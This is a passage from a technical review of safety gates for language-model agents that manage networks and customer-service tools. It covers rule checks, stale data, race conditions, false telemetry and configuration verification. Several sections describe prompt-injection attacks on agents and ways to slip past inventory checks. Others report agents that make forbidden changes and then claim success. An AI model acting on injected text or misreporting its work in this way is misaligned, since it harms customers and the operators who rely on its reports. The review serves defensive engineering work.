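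How a controller responds to a refusal also affects the outcome. In another test, Liu and colleagues emulated a radio cell in which a second program kept changing the settings that a controller was trying to adjust. Their gate refused commands that were based on outdated settings, and it was equally strict in both versions of the test. When the controller waited for its next scheduled decision after a refusal, 77.3% of data transfers arrived on time, compared with 89.9% when it immediately read the new settings, recalculated and tried again. The retries added about three commands to the usual 55 in each test block.

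Another experiment simulated 720 refused requests of each of several kinds. Resending a repairable request unchanged never worked, while correcting it according to the stated reason always did. When no correction could make a request acceptable, a program that followed the reasons kept trying in half of the cases until the test stopped it after 24 submissions. A low limit on retries and a rule that each attempt must make progress ended all of these loops, half of them by passing the request to a person. Scripts wrote the corrections in these tests, and a language model might misread reasons that the scripts handled correctly.

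### Scoring a gate with somebody else's rules

The experiments outside networking are larger, and one of them avoids scoring a gate by the same rules it enforces. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system that turns a written company policy into rules for an agent's tool calls. They tested it on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that Hong and colleagues also used. To count violations, they wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline tasks and 11 for the retail tasks.

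The agent ran on Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. Without the gate, 66.3% of its changes to the airline's database broke a rule in the separate set, compared with 2.6% with the gate. In the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. These figures are more informative than a zero because they include violations that the gate missed. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 involved two rules for which the gate had no equivalent.

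The result still depends on the people who write the scoring rules. Yu and colleagues first measured a gated rate of 3.3% for the shop. They then had another language model review a sample of 160 changes. It agreed with the scoring rules only half the time, which is no better than chance for that sample, and many of the disagreements were its own mistakes. But it also found three violations that the rules had missed. Adding two rules to cover them raised the gated rate to 6.9%.

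Ambiguous policy text can matter even more. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change. Reading one "yes" as confirmation of every change in an announced list, rather than only the first, lowers the violation rate without the gate from 66.3% to 36.8%.

The two rule sets also shared an error, so comparing them could not reveal it. Both forbid any flight change on a basic-economy ticket, although the policy allows a passenger to move to a better cabin on the same flights. The gate therefore refused some legitimate upgrades, and the scoring rules counted upgrades as violations.

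For networks, it would help to score plans by their effect on traffic instead of by another list of rules. An emulated network can show whether a plan restored the slice, whether other customers lost packets, and whether it caused harms that nobody thought to write a rule against. Liu and colleagues come closest to this, but they use a model with simplified physics and scripted requests.

### How much of a policy rules can cover

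Hong and colleagues found that rules could enforce 74% of requirements overall, but the share varied considerably by agent. Rules could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for an airline agent, 17 of 18 for a car voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Checks on the arguments of a tool call, such as whether the ticket belongs to the customer, were enough for about half to four fifths of the enforceable requirements.

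The 74% is the share among requirements that somebody had already tried to make precise, so the sample is biased towards rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that only seven of them stated their requirements precisely enough to verify. They took the airline and car policies from those seven. For the medical agent, they asked language models to write a policy with verifiable rules.

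The requirements that could not be written as rules concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. Common sense matters much more than tone in network management. For example, an operator's handbook might tell engineers to avoid disruptive work at busy times unless it is urgent, but a program cannot decide what is urgent. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing such requirements with stricter or cruder ones that a program can check, such as no restarts between 7:00 and 23:00. This rule will sometimes block an urgent repair, so an engineer needs a way to override it.

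Telecom standards are more precise than most company policies, so it may be possible to write a higher share of their topology requirements as rules. Nobody seems to have measured that share. G-SPEC's 88 rules can't provide an estimate, because Vijay and Ethiraj did not list the requirements they were unable to write as rules.

### Whether agents finish more tasks

On the customer-service tasks, adding a gate made an agent more useful more often than it made it less useful, even though a gate can only take options away. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four small checks to an airline agent, and its success rate rose by 12 percentage points. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in this and the other two studies. "Clear" means the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

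| Study | Tasks | Model | Without gate | With gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Airline | GPT-4o | 36 | 48 | Unclear |
| Hong and colleagues | Airline | GPT-5 | 68 | 70 | Unclear |
| Hong and colleagues | Car assistant | GPT-5 | 59 | 72 | Clear |
| Hong and colleagues | Medical records | GPT-5 | 59 | 67 | Clear |
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6 | 42.0 | Clear |
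| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2 | 71.6 | Clear |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2 | 47.6 | Unclear |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8 | 46.8 | Clear |
| Yu and colleagues | Retail | Gemma 4 26B | 52.4 | 50.2 | Unclear |

Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o mini test with 15 new runs of each task and found almost exactly the same gain. They did not repeat the GPT-5.2 test, where the lower end of the estimated gain is only 0.4 points. All of these models are now behind the best available, and the checks can improve a model's results less if it breaks fewer rules.

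They attribute the gain to the gate turning silent mistakes into error messages while the agent can still do something else. The airline's cancellation tool accepts any well-formed request, even when the policy forbids the cancellation. The agent cancels the ticket, receives no error and reports success, but the database is now wrong and the task has failed. In their tests, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

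The improvement was largest on the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked an action. Success on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, the change was small enough to be chance. Even with the gates, two thirds of the runs on those 26 tasks failed, so blocking a wrong action often doesn't lead the agent to the right one.

The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced the policy. The same limit probably applies to networks, because controllers and equipment reject many invalid commands on their own. For example, G-SPEC's topology rule forbids a link between an AMF and a UPF. A graph accepts any edge that a program adds, but real equipment would probably have rejected this link because an AMF has no interface to a UPF. A gate is more valuable for changes that the equipment will accept, such as moving a second slice onto a path that has no room for it.

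Another reason to doubt that the gains carry over is that in many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and the correct outcome is to change nothing. With the gate, the Llama agent in the study by Yu and colleagues completed 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 database changes across all the runs, so at least 89 of its successes involved no change. A network repair has to change something, so a gate that is mainly good at preventing changes would do much worse there.

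A rule-based gate performed at least as well as a second language model in these tests. Yu and colleagues built a version in which a model reads the conversation and decides whether to approve each change. It completed 47.2% of the airline tasks, about the same as the rules, but the runs took 74% longer. With a weaker model as the checker, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the rules. The extra time would be acceptable in the management layer, so for networks the stronger argument for rules is that their decisions do not depend on the model.

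### When the rules refuse good work

Reddy and colleagues examined their four checks separately and found that nearly all of the 12-point gain in average success came from the check on cancellations, which was right every time it refused. Another check was right in only 5% of its refusals, which nobody would have noticed from the average alone. An operator needs the same breakdown for each rule, with an engineer judging a sample of its refusals.

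Rules that a language model writes need even more scrutiny. In Yu and colleagues' system, a model reads each clause of the policy and chooses from a fixed list of conditions and tools. A program then checks for rules that cannot work. In the retail policy, for example, the clause "authenticate the user first" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. The blocked tools included the two that perform the login, so no customer could log in and every tool stayed blocked.

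The program had to repair or reject 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft retail rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all of the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work. A more capable model also produced faulty drafts. The checks need only the list of tools and their arguments, so a network operator could write similar ones with little effort. In a network, the equivalent mistake would be a rule that blocks all changes to a UPF until its status is ACTIVE, including the command that activates it.

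Some bad rules pass all such checks. A phone company's policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. In those that had ended well, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

Network operators can test a new rule against their own records of past changes. If the rule would have refused most of the changes that worked, someone should review it before the gate uses it. The published version of G-SPEC's topology rule would fail this test because it rejects the ordinary link between an AMF and a base station. The test is weaker for rules about rare disasters, which may not appear in the records, and it requires knowing the state of the network at the time of each change.

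In these studies, the refusals that most reduced agents' success at their tasks came from rules against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks. Some of their rules allow an agent to send or change something only if the user has named the recipient or object. On tasks in the workplace chat tool Slack, attacks succeeded 70.5% of the time without the gate and never with it. But when there was no attack, the gate lowered the agent's success rate from 90.5% to 14.3%. On banking tasks, the rate fell by only about 8 percentage points.

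The check interfered heavily with Slack tasks because users often ask the agent to read something and then act on what it finds. Network repair also works this way. An operator who asks for a slice's latency to be restored doesn't name the faulty path or the UPF that should take over, because finding them is the agent's job. A rule that the operator must name every element would block almost every repair.

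Checking each element against an inventory avoids this drawback, but an attacker can get past the check by choosing an element that is in the inventory. Similarly, in the banking tests, where the rules also accept anyone the customer has paid before, the agent sent an unrequested payment to such a person in 8 of 288 attacks. On a network, a false entry in a trouble ticket could lead an agent to move a slice to a UPF that exists, is running and has room, but is reserved for another customer.

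## When the graph no longer matches the network

A gate's guarantee depends on an accurate graph. The simplest cause of inaccuracy is delay, because equipment can fail while the graph still shows it working.

### A link that failed seconds ago

Vijay and Ethiraj give the example of a link that goes down 30 seconds before the graph is updated. Suppose the graph records path B as healthy at 09:00:00, the link it uses fails at 09:00:02, and the graph is updated at 09:00:32. A plan that moves S1 to path B between the failure and the update can satisfy every rule and still cut the customer off.

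G-SPEC addresses this with its freshness rule, which is meant to refuse any plan that relies on records more than 15 seconds old. For path B, the rule would refuse the move from 09:00:15 onward, but the gate would accept it for the 13 seconds before that. A stricter limit would shorten this interval but could not remove it, because a link can fail immediately after a report that it works. The published rule also covers only network functions, so it never checks the age of a link's record, even though the G-SPEC paper's own example is a failed link.

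The rule's effect also depends on what the timestamp records. Suppose reports arrive steadily, but the data pipeline delays each one by 30 seconds. If the timestamp records when the graph received the report, every record looks fresh and the rule never refuses a plan. With the time of the device's measurement instead, the rule refuses every plan. This is inconvenient but correct for data that old, and the refusals will soon prompt someone to fix the pipeline.

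The limit on data age has to suit the equipment and the task. With a 15-second limit, a device that reports once a minute has a recent enough record only a quarter of the time, so the gate would refuse about three quarters of the plans that use it. Liu and colleagues set their limits by hand, at 30 seconds for saving energy and 10 seconds for protecting slices.

The data also age after the check. G-SPEC checks the whole plan only once, before executing it. If the plan starts a new UPF, which can take 15 to 45 seconds, and then moves a slice to it, the data used to check the second step are too old by the time that step runs. A safer gate would repeat the check before each step.

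Vijay and Ethiraj acknowledge the "blind interval" and suggest that future work address it by querying the equipment directly to confirm that the links in a plan exist. This seems well worth doing, since a plan usually involves only a few elements and a direct query would reduce the age of the data to about a second.

Agents often act because something has just failed, and the graph is more likely than usual to be wrong at that moment. If a link fails once a month and the graph takes 30 seconds to update, the graph is wrong about that link for an average of only about one second in 86,000. But a cut cable or a power failure can take down several links at once, so the path an agent chooses as a replacement is more likely than usual to have failed too.

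Delay can also make the gate reject a good plan. If engineers have just repaired path B and the graph still shows it as down, the gate rejects a plan to move S1 there. When S1 is working, wrongly rejecting a move is better than wrongly approving one, because the customer keeps the existing service and the agent can try again after the next update. When S1 is already down, the rejection prolongs the outage, while moving S1 to a path that turned out to be down would do little harm. An operator could therefore accept older data for plans that affect only slices without service, as long as those plans cannot overload other slices.

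### Two plans for the same 40 Mbps

Even when the graph is current, two plans that pass separately can overload a path together. Suppose path B has a capacity of 100 Mbps and carries 60 Mbps, and two agents each propose adding a 30 Mbps slice. Either plan alone would bring the load to 90 Mbps, but both together would bring it to 120 Mbps.

Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. It is also common in agents' work outside networks. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, built from 66 office, banking and travel tasks. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts on the assumption that it has not changed.

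One study tested three defences with GPT-4o, now an old model: rewriting the user's request, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and merging such pairs into one call. Together these reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three tasks if each ran once. Merging the calls had a clearer effect, cutting the average gap between check and use from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, mainly because the model no longer ran between the two steps. A shorter gap makes an accidental conflict less likely but doesn't rule it out.

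A lock prevents this. The first agent locks path B before reading its load and holds the lock until the change is complete, so the second agent has to wait or give up. This is safe, but it is slow if the agent holds the lock while a model runs and a UPF starts. Two agents can also block each other forever if each holds a lock on a path that the other needs.

Version numbers avoid the waiting. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change, and a write succeeds only if the number has not changed since the agent read the record. The second plan then fails, and its agent has to start again. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes such a system for agents that edit shared files. After refusing a write, the system briefly reserves the file for the agent that attempted it, so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work.

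*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes one test in which an editing agent and a reviewing agent competed. Locks and checks at the moment of writing each discarded the reviewer's result in every session, after the model had produced it. Locks could have prevented these wasted model calls, but the implementation called the model anyway.

### What to compare at the moment of writing

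A version number changes even when the edit is harmless. If somebody corrects the description of path B, its version number goes up and a valid plan fails. The system can instead test the condition the plan depends on again at the moment of writing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or granting a role, in a real database. A second program made a change just before each write.

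| What the system compares | Harmless changes that block the write | Safe completions, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the database changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version number | 80% | 38.1% |
| The condition itself | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe write under the conditions the researchers specified. The 80% is a result of the test's design, since it is the share of harmless changes that touched the same record. That share might be very different in a real network.

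In the result most relevant to G-SPEC, a program that checked the condition and then wrote in a separate step made unsafe writes in 45.5% of the tests, the same rate as a program that did not check at all. This is a worst case because another program always interfered in the gap between the check and the write, but G-SPEC leaves the same gap between its check and its execution loop.

Rechecking works only for conditions that have been written down. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the specified conditions, and all five got past this check. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports the same limit in a system that checks again just before release. The system let all 700 harmless cases through, but it also allowed invalid actions in 25% of the full set of attacks because those actions broke requirements it did not represent.

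When the model had to state which version it had read, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software around the model recorded the version. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one in its prompt in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the other program's change then raised the version counter to that number, and the write went through.

On path B, the two plans write to different slices, so neither changes the version of the record that the other writes. Both version checks pass, and the path is overloaded. Database researchers call this write skew. Zheng and colleagues note that a condition that depends on other records requires coordination with whatever changes them.

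The simplest solution is to store the bandwidth already promised in path B's own record. The gate accepts a plan for 30 Mbps only if

promised + 30 ≤ 100,

and adds the 30 in the same indivisible step. The first plan raises the total from 60 to 90, and the second fails. If the first plan had needed only 10 Mbps, both would have fitted, whereas a version check would have refused the second. This is a reservation, and it needs an expiry time in case the plan never runs. The gate can give the capacity back only after confirming that the network did not apply the change.

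### Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation step by step

Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation (PRGA), designed by Liu and colleagues, combines several of these mechanisms for slow control decisions in radio networks. For example, an agent might see that a cell has little traffic and propose putting it to sleep.

PRGA starts with local checks, which need no new data. It rejects the request if the format is wrong, the deadline is too close, the agent's data are too old, or a reversible action comes without a valid way to undo it. It then calculates a risk score,

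r = 0.3a + 0.3s + 0.2c + 0.2n,

where a is the inherent risk of the action (0.5 for putting a cell to sleep), s is the age of the data as a share of the limit, c measures conflict with other active requests, and n is how heavily the affected equipment is in use. With data 15 seconds old, no conflicts and 30% use, the score is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.36.

PRGA rejects an action that scores 0.80 or higher. It allows one that scores 0.30 or lower without further evidence, provided that the other checks pass and a separate estimate based on earlier simulations is also low enough. The example falls between these thresholds, so PRGA requires more evidence. With completely fresh data, the score would have been 0.21. The weights and thresholds are hand-set defaults, but requiring more evidence when the data are older is sensible. PRGA also requires more evidence if the agent's own risk estimate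 differs from PRGA's by more than a set tolerance, 0.15 by default.

The next step is to fetch that evidence, such as how much capacity the neighbouring cells have. Separate verifiers then vote. A request passes only if all of them approve, a single veto rejects it, and an undecided vote sends it to a person. In the simulations, fetching evidence only when necessary used a median of only 7.4% less data than fetching it every time, because 81% of requests needed it anyway. A decision took about 3 milliseconds without a fetch and 1.8 seconds with one, and the network can change during those 1.8 seconds.

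PRGA therefore checks again at release. It compares the current version of the affected equipment's settings with the version it evaluated, and checks any lease (a temporary exclusive claim). If both checks pass, it sends the command. In the radio emulation, comparing the version, applying the command and raising the version number were one indivisible step. The researchers changed the version at the last moment in 13 valid trials, and PRGA refused the command every time.

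A refused agent can retry up to three times, but each attempt has to make progress, for example by breaking fewer rules or responding to a change in the equipment. After two attempts in a row without progress, PRGA passes the request to a person. In simulations of repairable requests, allowing three retries instead of one raised the share that ended safely from 93.5% to 100%, and five retries brought no further benefit.

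In the emulation, retrying immediately after a refusal, with the recheck unchanged, raised the share of on-time data transfers from 77.3% to 89.9%. The gain came from the faster response, as the median time from a refusal to the next accepted command fell from 0.53 to 0.18 seconds. All 343 new commands succeeded.

The controller in this test was a short script. Without the immediate retry, it would make its next decision within a second anyway. Retrying with a language model that needs two seconds per answer would have taken longer than waiting for that decision. The result supports leaving quick corrections to ordinary code, but it does not show that a language model would achieve the same gain.

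Another experiment shows that a version check can miss a lease. The researchers had not set up the lease comparison for this test, and another program's lease did not raise the version number. In 66 of 72 four-minute test periods, commands went out while another program held an exclusive lease. With an added reservation check, this happened in none, but the completion rate for requests that were not meant to conflict fell by about 8 percentage points. Some of the earlier completions had been improper, but the new check also refused 368 requests from the lease holders themselves because it did not test who owned a lease.

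PRGA's guarantee assumes that every other write to the equipment's settings raises the version number. An engineer's change from the command line may not raise it, and a link failure does not, because nothing is written. The recheck therefore protects against competing software, but a physical fault still goes unnoticed until it shows up in a measurement.

### Data that are fresh and false

Liu and colleagues assume that nobody acts maliciously, but Bilal and colleagues' survey includes compromised operational evidence among the threats to network agents. A compromised device can report a false load, and hostile text in a log or trouble ticket can lead a model to a wrong diagnosis. If the software that builds the graph reads the same source, the false information enters the graph too. The gate then checks the plan against the same false information that misled the model, so the plan passes.

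False data can arise without an attacker. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines every major outage in a large cloud provider's wide-area network between 2019 and 2024. Incorrect input to the central controller was the most common cause, accounting for more than a third of the outages.

In one incident, a faulty update caused programs to assemble their part of the topology before all the routers had answered. The resulting topology lacked about a third of the network's real capacity. The controller calculated the best possible routes for this smaller network, and the real one became congested. The input checks tested only for obvious errors, such as an empty region, and every region still had some capacity. Similarly, a graph can satisfy every SHACL rule and still be false.

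One protection is provenance, a record of where each fact came from, when it was measured, and which software has changed it since. A gate can use this record to require that capacity figures come from measurements rather than ticket text. If an operator discovers a compromised router, the record also shows which facts to remove. PRGA keeps such a record but completes it only after the decision, so it helps an investigation but doesn't prevent the error. Provenance also establishes only where a fact came from, so it can't rule out false data that a compromised router sends under its own name.

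Comparing independent signals tests whether the graph's content is correct. CrossCheck, a system by Krentsel and colleagues, relies on the fact that traffic sent from one end of a link should arrive at the other, and traffic that enters a router should leave it. If a router takes in 200 Mbps and its other links carry away 120, the last link must carry about 80, even if its own counter shows zero. CrossCheck combines such estimates by repeated voting. To decide whether a link is up, it takes a majority of five signals: the physical status at each end, the result of regular test messages at each end, and whether the link seems to carry traffic.

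These relations hold well in practice. On the network studied, the two ends of a link reported different statuses only 0.02% of the time, and for 95% of links the two traffic counters differed by less than 4%. CrossCheck ran alongside this network for four weeks without controlling anything. It raised no false alarms and detected the one known case of bad input, a bug that had doubled all the traffic figures in one database. Engineers had taken most of three days to notice the bug. One incident is not much evidence, but in simulations CrossCheck also detected every error that removed at least 5% of the total traffic.

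A check takes about 10 seconds, so it suits the management layer. But it would use up much of a 15-second freshness limit if the gate waited for the result before accepting the data.

CrossCheck is weakest when sources agree and are wrong. If the counters at both ends of a link wrongly show zero, CrossCheck has to rely on the traffic on neighbouring links and a separate estimate of the link's load, which it calculates from the reported traffic demand and the routers' forwarding tables. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck repairs false counters confined to one link, assuming that the rest of the data are sound. In a harder simulation, more than a quarter of the routers wrongly reported all their links as down, and CrossCheck corrected about two thirds of the false link states.

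They tested bugs rather than attacks. Bugs in different parts of a router rarely coincide, and in five years of major outages they found no case in which two of their three classes of signal were faulty at the same time. An attacker who controls several sources can make them agree, so a majority vote may pick the false value. Even without an attacker, two databases that copy from the same collector count as one source. Some facts also have no physical counterpart to measure; for example, no traffic counter can confirm that a UPF is reserved for a particular customer.

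When sources disagree, ordinary code should decide which one to believe, because models can be bad at it. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave contradictory observations to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options, and asked it where to place a service. Jev chose correctly in 50 of 120 cases, but in only 11 of 120 when newer evidence had already settled the contradiction. A program that compares timestamps could have discarded the outdated observation before Jev chose.

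### Decisions that wait in a queue

Even accurate data go out of date if a decision is left waiting in a queue, and researchers rarely measure this. Li and colleagues reviewed 139 families of work on interpreting requests and making decisions for network control, counting a paper and its related versions as one family. In 50 families, researchers claimed that their system was fast enough for a particular control loop or time limit, but only four of those families included a measurement that matched the claim. The other 46 systems may also be fast enough.

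Testing one request at a time cannot show the delays caused by queueing. Li and colleagues simulated a decision that took half a second, then made a route change on a network of eight routers. When they sent requests one at a time, all 300 finished within the 10-second limit. They then let requests arrive at an average of 4.992 per second, with only one decision at a time, and replayed the measured route-change times after each decision. None finished within the limit, and the median request took almost four minutes.

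The reason is simple arithmetic. The load on the decision-maker is

ρ = λS / c,

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, S is the time each decision takes, and c is the number of decisions that can run at once. Here ρ is 4.992 × 0.5 / 1, or about 2.5. Every second brings two and a half seconds of work, so the queue grows by about one and a half seconds. Li and colleagues began measuring after a minute, when the wait was already about 90 seconds. In the first few seconds, requests would still have met the limit.

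Delays can become serious before the system is overloaded. In a second test, which moved or scaled services on two servers, the decision took only 0.1 seconds and ρ was 0.95. The share of requests that finished within two seconds fell from 76.0% in isolation to 18.6%, because requests arrive unevenly and even a short burst creates a queue.

Few operators will receive five intents a second on an ordinary day, but a large fault can produce many at once. If a failure affects 100 slices and an agent handles the requests one by one at about 2.2 seconds each, roughly G-SPEC's speed, the last request waits more than three and a half minutes. If the system reads the graph when each request arrives, only the first six decisions finish before their data are 15 seconds old. It should therefore read the graph when each request leaves the queue.

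Running several models in parallel shortens the wait, but their plans then compete for the same surviving paths, so the final check and the reservation still have to happen one plan at a time. At G-SPEC's measured 0.14 seconds per check, a hundred checks would take about 14 seconds.

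## Changes that obey the rules and still break service

GPT-4 suggested restarting the AMF to fix a slow slice. This would leave the knowledge graph unchanged, so a gate that tests the graph after each action can stop the restart only if the simulation includes the interruption.

Even then, the status rule that Vijay and Ethiraj published does not separate safe restarts from harmful ones. If the simulation sets the AMF to DOWN and then back to ACTIVE, the rule refuses every restart, including one at night on an AMF that serves no phones. If the simulation uses STANDBY instead of DOWN, every restart passes, because the rule allows that status. The harm from a restart depends on how many phones rely on the AMF at that moment, and the graph does not contain that number.

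An operator could add the number and write a rule about the action instead of the resulting state. The gate would represent the action as a node in the hypothetical graph and permit a restart only if no device is registered with the target:

```
ex:RestartShape a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:RestartAction ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ( ex:target ex:registeredDevices ) ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
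        sh:maxInclusive 0 ] .
```

The example network has only one AMF, so this rule blocks the restart while any phone is registered. In a larger network, the agent could first move the phones to another AMF. The rule is easy to write once somebody knows what a restart does to phones. Rules are harder to write for damage that depends on how routers and traffic respond to a change, because a graph of elements and links does not describe this behaviour.

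### Paths that routers compute

The load rule for path B adds up the slices whose `usesPath` value is path B. But in an IP network, the routers determine the paths. Each router has a configuration file with link costs, filters and preferences. The routers exchange messages about the destinations they can reach, and each one builds a forwarding table from the messages it receives.

Suppose a plan raises the cost of a link in OSPF, a protocol that routers within one network use to find the lowest-cost paths. Traffic then moves to other links. If one of those links is on path B, it may become overloaded, but no triple about S1 or S2 has changed and the load rule still passes.

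Network verification computes such effects in advance. Fogel, Fung and colleagues, in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, describe Batfish, a tool that reads the configuration files before anyone applies them and derives the forwarding behaviour they would produce. It then tests properties of that behaviour and gives example packets that violate them. Three common properties are:

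- Reachability: traffic from router r can reach a block of addresses p.
- Isolation: traffic from r cannot reach p.
- Waypointing: traffic from r to p always passes through router w, for example because w has a firewall.

A network of three routers in a line, R1, R2 and R3, is enough to show the difference from a check on the graph. Some servers behind R3 have addresses in the block 10.0.0.0/24. The routers use BGP, a protocol in which neighbours announce the addresses they can reach. R2 has a filter that lists what it may announce to R1:

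```
ip prefix-list TO-R1 seq 5 permit 10.0.0.0/24
ip prefix-list TO-R1 seq 10 permit 10.0.1.0/24
```

An agent deletes the first line while tidying up. The router accepts the edit, every router is still active, and every link still exists. But R2 stops announcing the servers' addresses, so R1 has no route to the servers and drops traffic sent to them. Batfish would compute R1's new forwarding table, find no entry for the block and report that R1 can no longer reach it.

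Deleting both lines can have the opposite effect. On Cisco's IOS software, an empty prefix list permits everything, so R2 would announce all its routes to R1. That could break an isolation requirement. *Proactive Network Configuration Validation with Batfish*, by Fogel, Millstein and colleagues, gives an example in which one neighbour must be able to reach an address block and another must not.

A new link can also cause harm. If R2 has a firewall and a plan connects R1 directly to R3, R1 will normally prefer the shorter route. The servers stay reachable, but their traffic now skips the firewall, so only the waypoint test fails.

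A gate could run these tests alongside its SHACL rules, on snapshots like those Aether keeps. In the change process that Auge and colleagues use as their baseline, a review board then examines the results before approving deployment.

### How often a repair breaks something else

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, used Batfish to measure how well language models repair faulty configurations. Their benchmark, Cornetto, has 231 scenarios on networks of 20 to 754 nodes. The layouts come from real networks, but the configurations are synthetic. Each scenario contains one to eight faults, drawn from 27 types such as a missing line in a prefix list. On average the faults change 0.44% of the configuration lines and 6.8% of the network's forwarding properties, but in the worst case almost half of the properties change.

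The benchmark uses the properties of the correct network as its requirements, which avoids writing thousands of them by hand. But an operator who did the same with a live network would also turn any existing mistakes into requirements.

A model receives the layout, the faulty configurations and the list of broken requirements, and proposes edits. Suppose 100 requirements are broken and the edits restore 60 of them but break 10 others. The fix score is then 60/110, or 55%, and the regression rate is 10/110, or 9%, because both are measured against all the requirements broken at the start or by the edits. The share of healthy requirements that broke would usually be much smaller than the regression rate. The table gives the average scores and the percentage of scenarios in which the model restored everything and broke nothing.

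| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4 | 11.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2 | 13.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4 | 5.3 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9 | 12.8 | 16.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.5 | 4.9 | about 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 | 2.0 | about 1 |

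The paper lists the last two success rates as 0.03 and 0.01. These must be fractions, not percentages, because one success in 231 scenarios is already 0.4%.

GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest regression rate, but it repaired almost nothing. Claude 4.5 Opus has a fix score well below GPT-5.2's, but it completely solved nearly as many scenarios and broke less, which most operators would prefer.

Models usually did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the faulty files, even though the full set is much longer. This result is a concern for gates and agents that work on a small part of the network, because the effect of editing one router depends on how others are configured.

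In the follow-up study *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) let models look up files, edit them step by step and run the verifier at any point. For GPT-5 mini, access to the verifier cut the regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suspect that verifier access made the model more cautious. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved on both measures.

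The verifier tool gave the agents the same results that later determined their score, but some regressions remained. An agent can ignore a warning, and when an agent ran out of steps, the system submitted its current repair. A gate would have blocked the repairs that contained regressions, including the parts that worked.

### Higher scores on smaller networks

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates on a different task. Agents configure small emulated networks that run real router software, and hidden tests check the result. Four models each attempted 480 tasks with and without extended reasoning, for 3,840 runs in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without extended reasoning did best, passing 85.2%. With extended reasoning, it passed only 73.8%, partly because it sometimes gave up and submitted after a formatting error.

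In one published run, an agent had to influence the routes to three address blocks. When it added a setting for the third block, the router accepted it but replaced the setting for the first block without warning, because both applied to the same interface and direction. The agent noticed only because it checked the routing tables afterwards. It then restored the first setting and handled the third block on another router.

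An 85% pass rate may overstate how often the changes were harmless. The benchmark tests for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly prohibits them, so a configuration can pass even if it leaks routes or cuts off something outside the task. The benchmark also does not cover rollback or what happens while a change takes effect.

These scores go out of date quickly, and neither benchmark seems to have published results for the strongest current models. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly later results from a related test of diagnosing faults in Kubernetes, the system that ran the simulated 5G core in the G-SPEC experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. In one case, a network policy caused the fault by blocking traffic to a website's front end. The test measures diagnosis rather than repair, so it is weak evidence of how often such a model would break something.

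### Where verification goes wrong

The reliability of a verifier's answer depends on how accurately it models the routers. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that the tools did not support the protocols and features on their networks. Batfish models routers and firewalls but not the functions of a mobile core, so it could check whether a base station's packets can reach UPF-2, but not whether the AMF can register a phone.

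Even for a supported protocol, router software can deviate from the specification. When a router has several routes to the same destination, it chooses between them using an ordered list of tie-breakers. For one type of BGP network, FRRouting, a widely used open-source router program, applies two of these in the opposite order from the standard. A verifier that follows the standard will therefore sometimes predict the wrong path.

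An operator can instead run the real router software in an emulated network. This reproduces such quirks, but each run covers only one situation. A network with 100 links has 4,950 possible pairs of failed links, and a change that is harmless today may cut off a customer when one of those pairs fails. A symbolic verifier can cover all the pairs at once. Cornetto tested only one situation per scenario, so its scores do not account for repairs that would fail later in this way.

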